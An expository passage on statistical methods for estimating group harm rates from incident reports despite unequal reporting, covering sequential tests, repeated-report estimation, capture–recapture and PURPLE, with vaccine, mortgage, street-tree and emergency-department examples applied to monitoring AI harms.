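h = (report rate − f) ÷ (p − f),

provided that harmed people are more likely to report than unharmed ones. The original version divides every term on the right by the overall report rate, so that the report rate becomes the group's over-representation and the analyst can state p and f relative to the average.

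Even a small f matters when harm is rare, because harmless interactions far outnumber harmful ones. Group A has 98,000 interactions without harm. If one in 2,000 of them led to a false report, A would have 49 false reports on top of its 200 valid ones.

In one illustration from Dai and colleagues, a group is over-represented by 1.5, its unharmed members report at the average rate for the whole population, and its harmed members report at twice that rate. The formula gives (1.5 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1), a harm rate of 50%, which they call extremely high for any application. But this result assumes that harm only doubles the reporting rate. When harm is rare and most reports are valid, harmed people report far more often than the average person, who has nothing to report. In the running example, A's harmed members report at about 58 times the overall report rate and B's at about 17 times. Replacing the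 2 with 50 gives a harm rate of 1%, which is a fairly ordinary failure rate. The same over-representation is therefore compatible with either harm rate, depending on p, which nobody knows.

The February 2025 preprint contains a slip in a corollary about the gap between groups. Suppose all groups report equally readily and nobody files a false report. A group over-represented by β then has a harm rate of at least β times the overall rate, and some other group must be at or below the overall rate. The gap between those two harm rates is therefore at least

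(β − 1) × overall harm rate.

The preprint gives the bound as β − 1, but this should be multiplied by the overall harm rate. For example, if two equal-sized groups have harm rates of 3% and 1%, and the first sends 75% of the reports, that group is over-represented by a factor of 1.5. The corrected bound puts the gap at (1.5 − 1) × 2%, or at least 1 percentage point, which is consistent with the true gap of 2 points. The preprint's version would put it at 50 points or more. The error does not affect the relative-risk result or the experiments, but it matters for estimating an absolute gap from reports alone, because reports do not reveal the overall harm rate.

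### Testing as reports arrive

Someone running a database will want to check it continually. An ordinary test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance each time it is run, so anyone who reruns it after every report will sooner or later see an alarm even if no group is over-represented. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the probability of raising even one false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

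Dai and colleagues' simpler method, a sequential Z-test, counts each group's reports. It flags a group when its count exceeds the number expected if the group were over-represented by exactly β, plus a safety margin that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of reports. In one version, the margin is wide enough to be valid for any number of reports. Another version has a narrower margin that is strictly valid only for large numbers of reports. This version raises alarms sooner, so they start using it only after a minimum number of reports.

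Their other method imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the group is over-represented by more than β. After each report, the gambler's money is multiplied by

The value is 1 + λ × (1 − β × exposure share) if the report comes from the group, and 1 − λ × β × exposure share if it does not.

The stake, λ (lambda), lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a group has 10% of the exposure, β is 1 and the gambler always stakes 1. Each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.9, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends 10% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler facing fair or unfavourable bets has at most a one in ten chance of ever turning 1 unit into 10 (Ville's inequality). An analyst who accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm can therefore flag the group once the money reaches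 10.

If the group instead sends 20% of the reports, the money grows by about 4.5% per report and typically reaches 10 after around 50 reports. The best stake λ depends on how over-represented the group is, which is unknown in advance, so the test adjusts λ after every report with an algorithm from research on investment portfolios. The test must set each stake before the next report arrives, because a gambler who knew the report's contents could cheat.

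Testing many groups at once creates more chances for a false alarm. Dai and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 29 groups, the money has to reach 290 instead of 10. That threshold is 29 times higher, but reaching it in the example takes about 130 reports, only two and a half times as many as before, because the money grows by multiplication. In their vaccine data, the correction caused only a relatively minor delay.

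Both tests tend to take much longer to flag a small group than an equally harmed larger one, because they depend on the absolute gap between a group's share of reports and the threshold. A group with 1% of the exposure and 2% of the reports is also over-represented by a factor of 2, but the betting test would need about 1,450 reports to flag it, even if it used the best stake from the start.

### The vaccine experiment

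Dai and colleagues replayed the 2021 reports of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination from VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and took each group's share of vaccinations from government figures. Because those figures gave age and sex separately, the researchers multiplied the two shares to estimate the share for groups such as males aged 12 to 17. They accepted a 10% risk of any false alarm.

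Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table gives the number of reports each test needed and the date it would have raised the alarm.

| Threshold (β) | Z-test, large samples | Z-test, any sample size | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 (22 February) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 74 (31 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| 3 | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |

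The tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 later, between 8 May and 6 June, which fits the vaccine's approval for ages 12 to 15 on 10 May. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged some group within 100 reports in about 80 of 100 random reorderings of the reports. The large-sample Z-test did so in all 100, and the stricter Z-test in about 20.

Dai and colleagues chose β using the formula with false reports. They assumed that no group's false reports exceeded twice the average report rate, and treated any harm rate above zero as unacceptable. Under those assumptions, an alarm at β = 2 means only that the group has some real cases. The result on relative risk supports a stronger reading, in which an alarm at β = 3 means that young men had more myocarditis per vaccination than average unless they or their doctors reported at least three times as many cases per true case as average.

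A threefold difference in reporting is hard to believe here, because myocarditis often needs hospital care and health professionals are legally required to report certain problems to VAERS. Early publicity about young men may still have prompted some extra reports. A threefold difference is much more plausible for AI systems, because people may not notice a harm or know where to report it.

The experiment also had the advantage of starting with a complaint already chosen. The tests look for over-represented groups within one kind of complaint, so someone has to decide which complaint to study first. Dai and colleagues suggest that published case studies could have prompted the choice of myocarditis. The comparison doesn't establish that the vaccine caused the excess, because young men are more prone to myocarditis anyway. Vaccine regulators usually handle this by comparing reports with the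 number of cases expected without a vaccine.

### The mortgage experiment

For mortgages, Dai and colleagues had records of individual decisions, so they could check whether the flagged groups really suffered more harm. They used data on about 183,000 people who applied to three large US lenders in 2019. Journalists at The Markup had earlier found racial disparities in this data. Dai and colleagues counted it as harm when a lender refused a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They combined race, sex and age to define 115 groups.

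No complaints existed, so they simulated three patterns of reporting among rejected applicants. In the first, the reporting rate falls from 90% among those with healthy finances to 10% among those in the worst position. In the second, everybody reports. The third reverses the first, so most reports are false. They ran each test on 100 random orderings. For β = 1.6, the table gives the average number of reports before the first alarm, followed by the average true relative risk of the group it flagged.

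| Who reports most | Z-test, large samples | Z-test, any sample size | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 886; 1.68 | 11,755; 1.73 | 4,157; 1.82 |
| Everybody equally | 586; 1.69 | 7,410; 1.72 | 2,714; 1.75 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 271; **1.05** | 4,668; 1.72 | 1,688; 1.71 |

Dai and colleagues wanted to find groups with a relative risk of at least 1.2. Most combinations comfortably met that target. The exception was the large-sample Z-test with mostly false reports. The first group it flagged suffered on average only 5% more harm than the population, so an investigator following up would often have found little excess harm.

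This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a relative risk of 1.2 at β = 1.6 only if no group files more than 1.33 times the average number of reports per harm. Under the third pattern, one group filed 2.7 times the average, so the theorem guarantees only 1.6 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.6. But unequal reporting cannot fully explain the result, because the other two tests averaged about 1.7 under the same pattern. The large-sample test also did better at both neighbouring thresholds, averaging 1.47 at β = 1.4 and 1.58 at β = 1.8. Its tendency to raise an alarm after a few hundred reports probably contributed.

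Dai and colleagues consider their limits on unequal reporting generally reasonable once outliers are set aside. Under the third pattern, 95% of groups filed less than 1.8 times the average number of reports per harm, though the maximum was 2.7 times. But a monitoring system raises its first alarm about whichever group reaches the threshold first, and groups that over-report heavily tend to reach it sooner. With 115 groups, the top 5% is about six groups that could set off a misleading alarm, so the limit should cover outliers too.

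A more cautious limit means that the test needs far more reports to raise an alarm. With mostly valid reports, the betting test needed 638 reports on average at β = 1.2, which assumes that every group files the same number of reports per harm. It needed about 16,400 at β = 1.8, which allows one group to file 1.5 times the average. The stricter Z-test never raised an alarm at β = 1.8 within 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it, which is statistically valid on the same data. An analyst should then treat the early alarms as tentative, because they depend on the least plausible assumption about reporting.

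The simulation also doesn't test whether the method can find a group whose harmed members stay silent, which is the problem that matters most for groups like B. In all three patterns, the chance of reporting depends on an applicant's finances and not on their group, so harmed people in every group are equally likely to report. The groups differ only in how many false reports they send, so the experiment tests only whether the method works despite false reports.

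### When the harmed group stays silent

In the running example, group B has a third of the exposure but only 23% of the reports. Its over-representation is 0.69, so a threshold of 1 or more should never flag it, even though its true relative risk is 1.5. Group A has two thirds of the exposure and 77% of the reports, so its over-representation is 1.15, even though its true relative risk is only 0.75.

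An analyst who assumes equal reporting and sets β to 1 will probably flag A. With the best stake in the betting test, each report from A multiplies the gambler's money by about 1.15 and each report from B multiplies it by about 0.69. After 200 reports from A and 60 from B, a gambler who started with 1 unit has about 700, well above the threshold of 20 for two groups and a 10% risk of false alarm. A real run would accumulate evidence more slowly because it would have to learn the stake, but further reports would only strengthen the case for the wrong conclusion. The test correctly detects that A is over-represented among the reports. The error comes from assuming equal reporting, which leads the analyst to treat over-representation as evidence of greater harm.

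A modest allowance for unequal reporting avoids the false conclusion about A. With b at 1.25, the theorem guarantees only that A's relative risk is at least 1.15 ÷ 1.25 = 0.92, which is below 1 and so no reason for alarm. The true value of b for A is 1.54, much smaller than the 3.33-fold difference in reporting between A and B, because A's members account for half of all the harm and so raise the average they are compared with. For the same reason, the break-even ratio of 1.67 between the groups corresponds to A filing only 1.15 times the average number of reports per harm. Since a small excess over the average can correspond to a large difference between groups, an analyst choosing b for a large group should start from a plausible difference between groups and convert it to a ratio to the average.

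Raising b does not help detect B, because allowing for more over-reporting makes every group harder to flag. To detect B, the analyst must instead assume that its members report *less* than average, and the evidence for that limit would have to come from outside the reports. Dai and colleagues state their theorem for over-representation above 1, but the proof also holds below 1. If the analyst had good evidence that B files at most half the average number of reports per harm, b for B would be 0.5, and its relative risk would be at least 0.69 ÷ 0.5 = 1.38. B would then count as a harmed group even though it is under-represented among the reports.

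## Can repeated reports of the same failure reveal the reporting rate?

When several people can report the same failure, repeated reports give some evidence of how readily people report. For example, if a tree falls on a New York street, any passer-by can report it through the city's 311 service, and the parks department records which reports concern the same tree. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses these repeats to estimate how quickly people report, without knowing how many trees fell. Dai and colleagues, whose tests need reporting rates as an input, cite this work as an example of how to estimate them.

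### How the method works

The method treats a failure as open from the moment it occurs until someone fixes it. While it is open, reports arrive at random at a constant average rate, λ (a Poisson process), and one report makes the next neither more nor less likely. The analyst cannot see failures that nobody reported, or when the reported ones began. But the first report proves that a failure exists, and from then on the analyst can count further reports:

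λ = later reports ÷ total time under observation.

Suppose an analyst follows 50 failures for four days each after their first report and counts 40 later reports. The reporting rate is 40 reports ÷ 200 incident-days = 0.2 a day, so the first report of a new failure takes 5 days on average. The analyst excludes first reports from the count because every failure in the file has one, however slowly people report.

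The analyst also has to stop counting at the right time. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is valid if the stopping time depends on the reporting rate only through the reports received so far. For example, the analyst can stop when the city inspects a tree, even if the city inspected it sooner because many people reported it. Stopping at the last report is a mistake because it relies on knowing that no more reports will come, and it leaves out the time without reports that follows. In simulations with a true rate of 2, stopping at the last report gave estimates of about 9, while stopping when the failure ended gave about 2.

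The rate can then correct the number of failures. The probability that a failure open for T days gets no report is e^(−λT). At 0.2 reports a day, a failure open for 10 days has an e^(−2) = 13.5% chance of never being reported, so

number of failures = reported failures ÷ (1 − e^(−λT)).

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 failures that stay open for 10 days. Each failure draws an average of 0.2 reports a day in the first district and 0.05 in the second, so the city hears of about 865 failures in the first and 393 in the second. From those counts, the first district seems to have more than twice as many failures. Dividing each count by the share of failures reported, 0.865 and 0.393, gives 1,000 for both.

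This correction is less reliable than the rate itself. It requires knowing how long all failures stay open, including unreported ones, which probably stay open longer because nobody comes to fix them. It also assumes that similar failures attract reports equally fast. Suppose 1,000 failures each stay open for 10 days, and half attract a report every 2 days on average while the other half attract one every 50 days. People report about 587 of them at least once. Most of these are the conspicuous failures that attract reports quickly, so the formula estimates a total of only about 594. Liu and colleagues let the rate vary with recorded features such as the type of problem and its risk, which reduces this error but cannot remove the part caused by differences that nobody recorded.

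### Street trees in New York and Chicago

The New York data cover 223,416 requests about street trees between mid-2017 and mid-2020. The city marks repeats only for problems it inspects, so Liu and colleagues dropped requests about uninspected problems. They also removed repeat calls from the same person, since these don't show that anyone else noticed the problem. This left 81,638 incidents. For each incident, they stopped counting reports at the inspection, the work order or 100 days, whichever came first.

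People reported dangerous trees much faster than damage to pavements and sewers. Reports of similar problems arrived about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Reporting rates were generally higher in densely populated areas and where residents were richer, whiter and more likely to have a degree. Rates also differed widely between areas of Chicago, based on 949,352 requests about roads and water, though some of the links with residents' characteristics differed from those in New York.

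The estimated gap in reporting delay between boroughs depends heavily on the choice of model. Liu and colleagues prefer a "zero-inflated" model, in which some incidents can never attract a second report, perhaps because an official has marked the tree as already reported. Under this model, an estimated 66% of incidents are of this kind, and the first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition takes an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Their published coefficients for a simpler model without such incidents imply a delay of about 12 days in both boroughs.

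The two models give similar estimates of the differences between types of problem but not of the difference between Manhattan and Queens, although Liu and colleagues describe the results as similar. Most incidents have only one report, either because people report slowly or because a second report was impossible, and the models divide these incidents differently between the two explanations. The zero-inflated model fits better for incidents with few reports, and the simpler model for those with many.

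Storms can be used to check predicted reporting delays because they bring down trees at a known time. After Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York in August 2020, Liu and colleagues compared the predicted delays with the actual time from the storm to the first report. When they sorted the incidents into 30 bins by predicted delay, the bins' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20 after Isaias and 0.13 after Ida in 2021.

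Reports arrive partly by chance, and comparing groups requires only averages, so weak predictions for single trees are not a serious problem. The predicted averages after Isaias were about the right size, which gives the zero-inflated model some support. But this check covers only damage that somebody reported within ten days, so it can't show whether the method correctly estimates how much damage nobody ever reported.

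### Learning from the neighbours

Another clue is that floods usually affect several adjoining areas at once. If people report flooding in most of the areas around one with no reports, that area has probably flooded too. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) builds a model on this idea. In the model, a small district is more likely to flood if its neighbours do, and the probability that someone reports the flood depends on who lives there. The model assumes no false reports.

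The model used roughly the first four hours of New York's flood reports after Hurricane Ida, when 177 of 2,221 districts had reported, to predict which others would report over the following week. Given one district that later reported and one that did not, it ranked the reporting district as more likely to report 68% of the time. Two methods that ignored under-reporting did so 63% and 65% of the time. Across three storms, the model estimated that white residents' average reporting rate was 24% higher than Black residents'.

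The prediction test provides little evidence about that 24% gap. A version of the model that assumed equal reporting everywhere also ranked 68% of pairs correctly. Nobody had a record of every flood, so Agostini and colleagues could test only whether the model predicted later reports, which come disproportionately from places where people report readily.

For an AI system, the "neighbours" could be similar requests or similar users. If a faulty update gives bad advice about one medicine, complaints from some of the people who asked about it suggest that others who asked were also harmed. This method works badly when the harm depends on group membership. If a system fails only on group B's dialect, the users most similar to a member of B who has not reported are other members of B, who also seldom report. The model will then wrongly estimate that members of B are rarely harmed.

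A more recent model, from *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025), combines 9.6 million New York reports with about a million government inspections, excluding inspections triggered by complaints. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with inspectors' later ratings, compared with 0.10 for a model that used reports alone. Most of that gain came from the inspections, and the reports added very little for four of the five problem types that had ratings.

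### Which AI failures can many people see?

Repeated reports are informative only if several people can come across the same failure independently. Liu and colleagues say their method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat or food poisoning, because the people who could report them are likely to talk to each other. They suggest using it for software bugs. AI failures can be private problems or ones that several users come across independently.

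| Failure | Who could report it | What repeated reports can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive AI-generated image on a public page | Anyone who sees the page | How many such images nobody reported |
| Defect that anyone can reproduce, such as a wrong answer to a common question | Everyone who runs into it | How many such defects nobody reported, but not how many people they harmed |
| Wrongly refused loan | The applicant | Nothing |
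| Harmful advice in a private chat | The user, perhaps a relative | Nothing |

Counting reproducible defects, which seem the natural equivalent of fallen trees, does not give a harm rate. Suppose one defect harms 30 of A's members a day, and 10% of them report it. Another harms 100 of B's members a day, and 3% of them report it. Each defect attracts 3 reports a day, so the method assigns them the same reporting rate, even though the second harms more than three times as many people. The number of reports is again the product of how many people are harmed and how likely they are to report. Cities avoid this problem because they want to count fallen trees, not the people who walk past them. The method could still help engineers estimate how many defects nobody has reported yet.

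Public outputs suit the method better, because one abusive image of one person is a single harm that many strangers can report. But the estimated reporting rate describes the people who see the image, who may not belong to the same group as the person it harms. The data are also hard to get. Online platforms publish how many notices they receive under the EU's Digital Services Act, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that these totals may include several reports of the same incident and don't link notices to the actions taken. The platforms could presumably group the notices by item.

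The AI Incident Database already groups its reports by incident, but the repeated reports are mostly news articles, and journalists often cover a story because others have. According to Mengesha and colleagues, contributors mostly submit articles they happen to read. Four articles about one incident therefore show that it was newsworthy, not that four witnesses came forward. A coordinated campaign of reports would also violate the assumption that reports are independent.

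The analyst must also decide when two reports concern the same failure. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the database uses the term "variants" for events with causes and harms similar to those of an earlier incident. If the analyst counts variants as repeat reports of the same failure, the estimated reporting rate will be too high and the estimate of unreported failures too low.

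### One person, two reporting channels

In the running example, every harm involves a different person, so strangers cannot confirm it. But the same person might report through two channels, such as the company's form and a consumer charity. Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate animal populations, in a method called capture–recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

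Suppose 60 of B's harmed members report to the company, 100 report to the charity, and 3 do both. The company's form therefore reached 3% of the people on the charity's list. If it reached the same share of everyone harmed, then 60 ÷ 0.03 = 2,000 people were harmed. In general,

people harmed = first list × second list ÷ people on both lists.

Dividing 2,000 by B's 50,000 interactions gives the correct harm rate of 4%, and the 3% is the rate at which B reports harm to the company. The two lists of reports therefore give separate estimates of B's harm rate and reporting rate.

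An overlap of 3 gives a very imprecise estimate. A standard 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the number harmed could be anywhere between roughly 680 and 9,700. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small samples, adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 61 × 101 ÷ 4 − 1 = 1,539. The analyst also has to recognise when the same person appears on both lists. Missed matches make the estimate too high, and false matches make it too low. An anonymous form might encourage people to report, but it could make the calculation impossible by preventing matching.

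The formula also assumes that the channels are independent, so people who report to the company are as likely as others to report to the charity. If they are more likely, and 12 people appear on both lists instead of 3, the estimate falls to 60 × 100 ÷ 12 = 500. B's harm rate would then seem to be 1%, half of A's, when it is really twice A's.

*On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) describes two ways dependence can arise. The channels may interact, for instance if the charity advises callers to complain to the company as well. People and events may also differ, so that people with serious harm or plenty of time report to both channels. Both examples increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, an error that *On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes as common in public health and demography. Dependence can also reduce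 the overlap and make the estimate too high. If the company quickly refunds people who complain, they have little reason to contact the charity, and an overlap of 1 would give an estimate of 6,000.

People who do not notice a harm cannot report it anywhere, and this alone makes the two channels dependent. In the earlier breakdown, only 30% of B's 2,000 harmed members noticed, or 600 people. If the channels are independent among those 600, and a tenth (60) report to the company and a sixth (100) to the charity, about 10 people should appear on both lists. The estimate is then 60 × 100 ÷ 10 = 600, the number who noticed. The same method would give 1,000 for A, so the estimated harm ratio would be 1.2 instead of 2, as it was with a survey.

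An analyst who doubts that the channels are independent can set a limit on the dependence, as *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) proposes. The usual measure is an odds ratio: the odds that someone who reported to the company also reported to the charity, divided by the same odds for someone who did not report to the company. Independence means a ratio of 1. With 12 people on both lists, 148 different people have reported, and

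people harmed = 148 + 352 × odds ratio.

An odds ratio of 1 implies that 500 members of B were harmed, and a ratio of 5.3 implies about 2,000. If the analyst knows that A's harm rate is 2%, B's rate is higher whenever more than 1,000 of its members were harmed. This requires an odds ratio above 2.4, which is not extreme if some people complain habitually.

### What a third channel adds

A third list lets the analyst measure the dependence between the first two. Suppose a regulator's questionnaire identifies 500 of B's harmed members, some of whom had also reported to the company or the charity. The company's and charity's lists still have 12 people in common.

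| | Found by the regulator | Not found by the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to both company and charity | 3 | 9 |
| Company only | 12 | 36 |
| Charity only | 22 | 66 |
| Neither | 463 | Unknown |

Among the people the regulator found, the analyst can count those who reported to neither of the other two channels. The odds ratio between those two channels, among the people the regulator found, is (3 × 463) ÷ (12 × 22) = 5.26. If the odds ratio is the same among everyone else, the number of people on none of the lists must be 5.26 × 36 × 66 ÷ 9 = 1,389. Adding the 611 people on at least one list gives the correct total of 2,000.

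The method now allows any two channels to depend on each other, but it assumes that the third doesn't change that dependence. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) calls this the assumption of no highest-order interaction, and notes that it becomes harder to interpret with more than three lists. We can't test the assumption from the lists alone, because a test would need the number of people who appear on none of them. Small counts are still a problem too. If 4 people instead of 3 had appeared on all three lists, with the other counts unchanged, the estimate of the unseen group would rise by a third.

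*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture–recapture on AI agents' actions that were missing from incomplete logs. The method's 95% intervals contained the true total in 269 of 277 usable runs, but the method could fail without warning when records were matched inexactly or the logs tended to lose the same actions.

The three public catalogues of AI incidents draw mostly on the news, so their overlap could at best help to estimate how many incidents reached the press. The way a catalogue is compiled can also change. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses four kinds of source, including the media and UN agencies, and finds that their overlap shifted considerably over the years, partly because the team compiling the records changed its methods. An analyst who pooled all the years could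 mistake such a shift for a change in the number of deaths.

If the regulator's questionnaire also depends on people knowing that the system harmed them, all three lists will miss the same 1,400 members of B, and the estimate will still be about 600. A third list would help count these people only if it could include harms they did not notice, as a company's own checks of its interactions might.

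## Can the features of an interaction separate harm from reporting?

Capture–recapture needs several reporting channels, and many AI products have only one. But the company that runs a product usually has a record of every interaction, including unreported ones, and can see what kind of task each involved. If some kinds of task cause more harm than others, comparing reports across tasks can help separate harm rates from reporting rates.

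*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson, 2024) introduced such a method for medical conditions that doctors often fail to diagnose. The method, PURPLE (Positive Unlabeled Relative Prevalence Estimator), estimates how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, without estimating how common it is in either. Applied to incident reports, it would estimate the harm ratio but not the harm rates.

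### Reports as positive and unlabelled cases

PURPLE builds on positive-unlabelled learning, in which the unlabelled cases include some positives. Here the labelled cases are diagnoses or, for AI systems, valid incident reports.

According to *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), most such methods assume that every positive case is equally likely to be labeled. For incident reports, this means that everyone who is harmed is equally likely to report it. The report rate for each kind of task is then its harm rate times the probability of reporting. An analyst can rank the tasks by harm rate without knowing that probability, but needs it to calculate the harm rates.

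Many methods estimate the propensity by assuming that some kinds of cases are always positive. Suppose a log shows that the system deleted the wrong file in 500 of group B's interactions, and 15 of the people affected complained. B's propensity would be 15 ÷ 500 = 3%, provided that people report deleted files as readily as other harms. Shanmugam and colleagues avoid this assumption because symptoms rarely make a diagnosis certain. Pregnancy complications, for instance, are more common among victims of partner violence but have many other causes.

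### How PURPLE estimates the harm ratio

PURPLE makes three assumptions. For incident reports, they are:

- There are no false reports.
- Within a group, harmed people are equally likely to report whatever the features of the interaction.
- Interactions with the same features are equally likely to end in harm in both groups.

Let x stand for the recorded features of an interaction and g for the user's group. Without false reports, an interaction leads to a report only if it ends in harm and the harmed person reports it:

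P(report, given x and g) = P(harm, given x and g) × P(report, given harm, x and g).

If features do not affect reporting within a group, x drops out of the last term. If group does not affect harm once the features are known, g drops out of the term before it. That leaves

P(report, given x and g) = P(harm, given x) × p for group g.

PURPLE models the probability that an interaction is reported as its probability of harm multiplied by its group's reporting propensity. It fits this product to the observed reports, using logistic regression for the harm probability and a single number for each group's propensity. Doubling every harm probability and halving both propensities would fit equally well, so the scale of the harm probabilities remains unknown. But PURPLE then divides one group's average harm probability by the other's, and an error in scale cancels because it multiplies both averages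 equally.

To show this in the running example, suppose its harm rates come from two kinds of task. In both groups, 1% of simple tasks and 5% of complex tasks end in harm. Simple tasks make up three quarters of A's tasks and one quarter of B's.

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, either group | 1% | 5% | 2% for A, 4% for B |
| A's interactions | 75,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
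| A's expected reports | 75 (0.1%) | 125 (0.5%) | 200 (0.2%) |
| B's interactions | 12,500 | 37,500 | 50,000 |
| B's expected reports | 3.75 (0.03%) | 56.25 (0.15%) | 60 (0.12%) |

The analyst sees everything except the harm rates. In both groups, complex tasks draw reports at five times the rate of simple ones, so they must be five times as harmful. For either kind of task, B's report rate is 0.3 times A's. PURPLE attributes this gap to differences in reporting because it assumes the same task is equally harmful for both groups. If a simple task counts as 1 unit of harm and a complex task as 5, A averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 units per task and B averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4. The estimated ratio of B's harm rate to A's is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, which is correct.

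Group A's harm rate could still be as low as 0.2%, if every harmed member of A reports, or as high as 40%, if every complex task ends in harm. Group B's rate is always twice A's, so it lies between 0.4% and 80%. An analyst who assumed that some kind of task always ends in harm would choose the top of both ranges and overestimate the harm rates twentyfold.

### When the system treats similar requests differently

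Now suppose both groups have A's mix of tasks, but the system harms B twice as often as A on every task. The overall harm rates are again 2% for A and 4% for B, and B still sends 60 reports.

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's harm rate | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| B's harm rate | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| A's report rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| B's report rate | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.12% |

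PURPLE fits these report rates exactly. Complex tasks again draw reports at five times the rate of simple ones, and B's report rate is 0.6 times A's on both. PURPLE therefore estimates that B's members report 0.6 times as readily as A's, when the true figure is 0.3. This error hides the whole disparity in harm, and since both groups have the same mix of tasks, PURPLE estimates a harm ratio of 1.

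When two groups have the same mix of features, PURPLE estimates the ratio of their harm rates as 1, whatever the reports contain. It can detect that group B suffers more harm because its members bring harder tasks, but it assumes that the same task carries the same risk of harm for both groups, which makes it a poor tool for investigating discrimination.

Recording more features does not always help. Suppose the system handles B's dialect badly and the analyst adds dialect as a feature. If only B's members use the dialect, A has no comparable interactions, and the model cannot separate the dialect's effect on harm from a difference in how B's members report. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, explain that if any case can have any chance of being labelled, nobody can know whether a missing label reflects low harm or low reporting.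 The analyst therefore needs something that affects harm but not reporting, which in PURPLE is the task. Selection models instead use something that affects reporting but not harm.

Shanmugam and colleagues consider groups that differ in risk even when their features match. For example, a woman and a man may arrive at a hospital with the same injuries, but partner violence is more likely to have caused the woman's. They suppose that, among people with the same features, the group with the higher overall rate has a rate α times the other group's, where α is greater than 1. PURPLE's estimate is then the true ratio divided by α, so it understates the disparity. In the example above, α is 2 and the estimate is 2 ÷ 2 = 1.

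PURPLE can find that a group suffers disproportionately when it doesn't, contrary to what Shanmugam and colleagues infer. This can happen because dividing by α can push the estimated harm ratio below 1 when the true ratio is above 1. Suppose three quarters of A's tasks are complex and three quarters of B's are simple. The system harms A on 1% of simple tasks and 5% of complex ones, and harms B three times as often on each. A's harm rate is 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 5% = 4%, and B's is 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 15% = 6%. The true ratio of B's harm rate to A's is therefore 1.5. PURPLE would estimate 0.5, which is still a lower bound, wrongly implying that A suffers twice as much harm as B.

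The relationship is more useful as a sensitivity analysis:

harm ratio (B to A) = PURPLE's estimate × (B's harm rate ÷ A's on the same task).

With the original mix of tasks, where PURPLE's estimate is 2, A could be worse off only if the system harmed A more than twice as often as B on the same task. A company might be able to measure this same-task difference by giving its system identical tasks in each group's usual wording. The tests would need to resemble real requests, but they would not depend on user reports.

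### When people report some tasks more readily

PURPLE's assumption about reporting within each group can also fail. Suppose mistakes in simple tasks are easier to notice, so both groups report them twice as readily as mistakes in complex tasks. With the original mix of tasks, complex tasks draw reports at only 2.5 times the rate of simple ones, and the estimated harm ratio falls from 2 to about 1.55. If people reported mistakes in simple tasks more than five times as readily, the estimate would fall below 1, making the less harmed group appear more harmed.

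Reporting seems likely to vary with the features of an interaction. Bekker and Davis describe a common pattern in which positive cases that look more like negative ones are less likely to be labeled. For example, a disease with few symptoms is harder to diagnose. Shanmugam and colleagues found only small errors when they simulated diagnosis rates that varied with a patient's features, but the size of the error depends on how strongly reporting varies.

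A fit check would not reveal the problem here, because both groups share the same pattern. It can help when the pattern differs between groups. For example, if only B's members overlooked mistakes in complex tasks, the ratio of the report rate for complex tasks to the rate for simple tasks would be lower for B than for A.

### Tests on simulated patients

Shanmugam and colleagues first tested PURPLE on invented data, where they knew the true ratio. Of the methods they compared, only PURPLE was accurate whether or not the features perfectly separated healthy from sick patients. They then used records of about 450,000 hospital visits and simulated which patients had a condition, based on their diagnosis codes. In four versions of this test, some of the other methods gave ratios more than four times the true value, while PURPLE stayed accurate.

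These simulations show that the calculation works on realistic medical records with thousands of features. Because they generated data that satisfied PURPLE's assumptions, they are not evidence that those assumptions hold for real patients. The estimates became somewhat less accurate when up to 20% of the diagnoses were false.

### Partner violence in emergency departments

Shanmugam and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors correctly diagnose only about a quarter of partner-violence cases. They applied PURPLE to emergency department visits by adult women, using a sample of about 15.4 million visits across the US in 2019 and records of 293,297 visits to one hospital in the Boston area. The table gives each group's estimated rate of partner violence divided by the rate among other patients.

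| Group | US sample | Boston-area hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On Medicaid (insurance for people with low incomes) | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| On Medicare (insurance mainly for people over 65) | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Not legally married | Not recorded | 1.48 |
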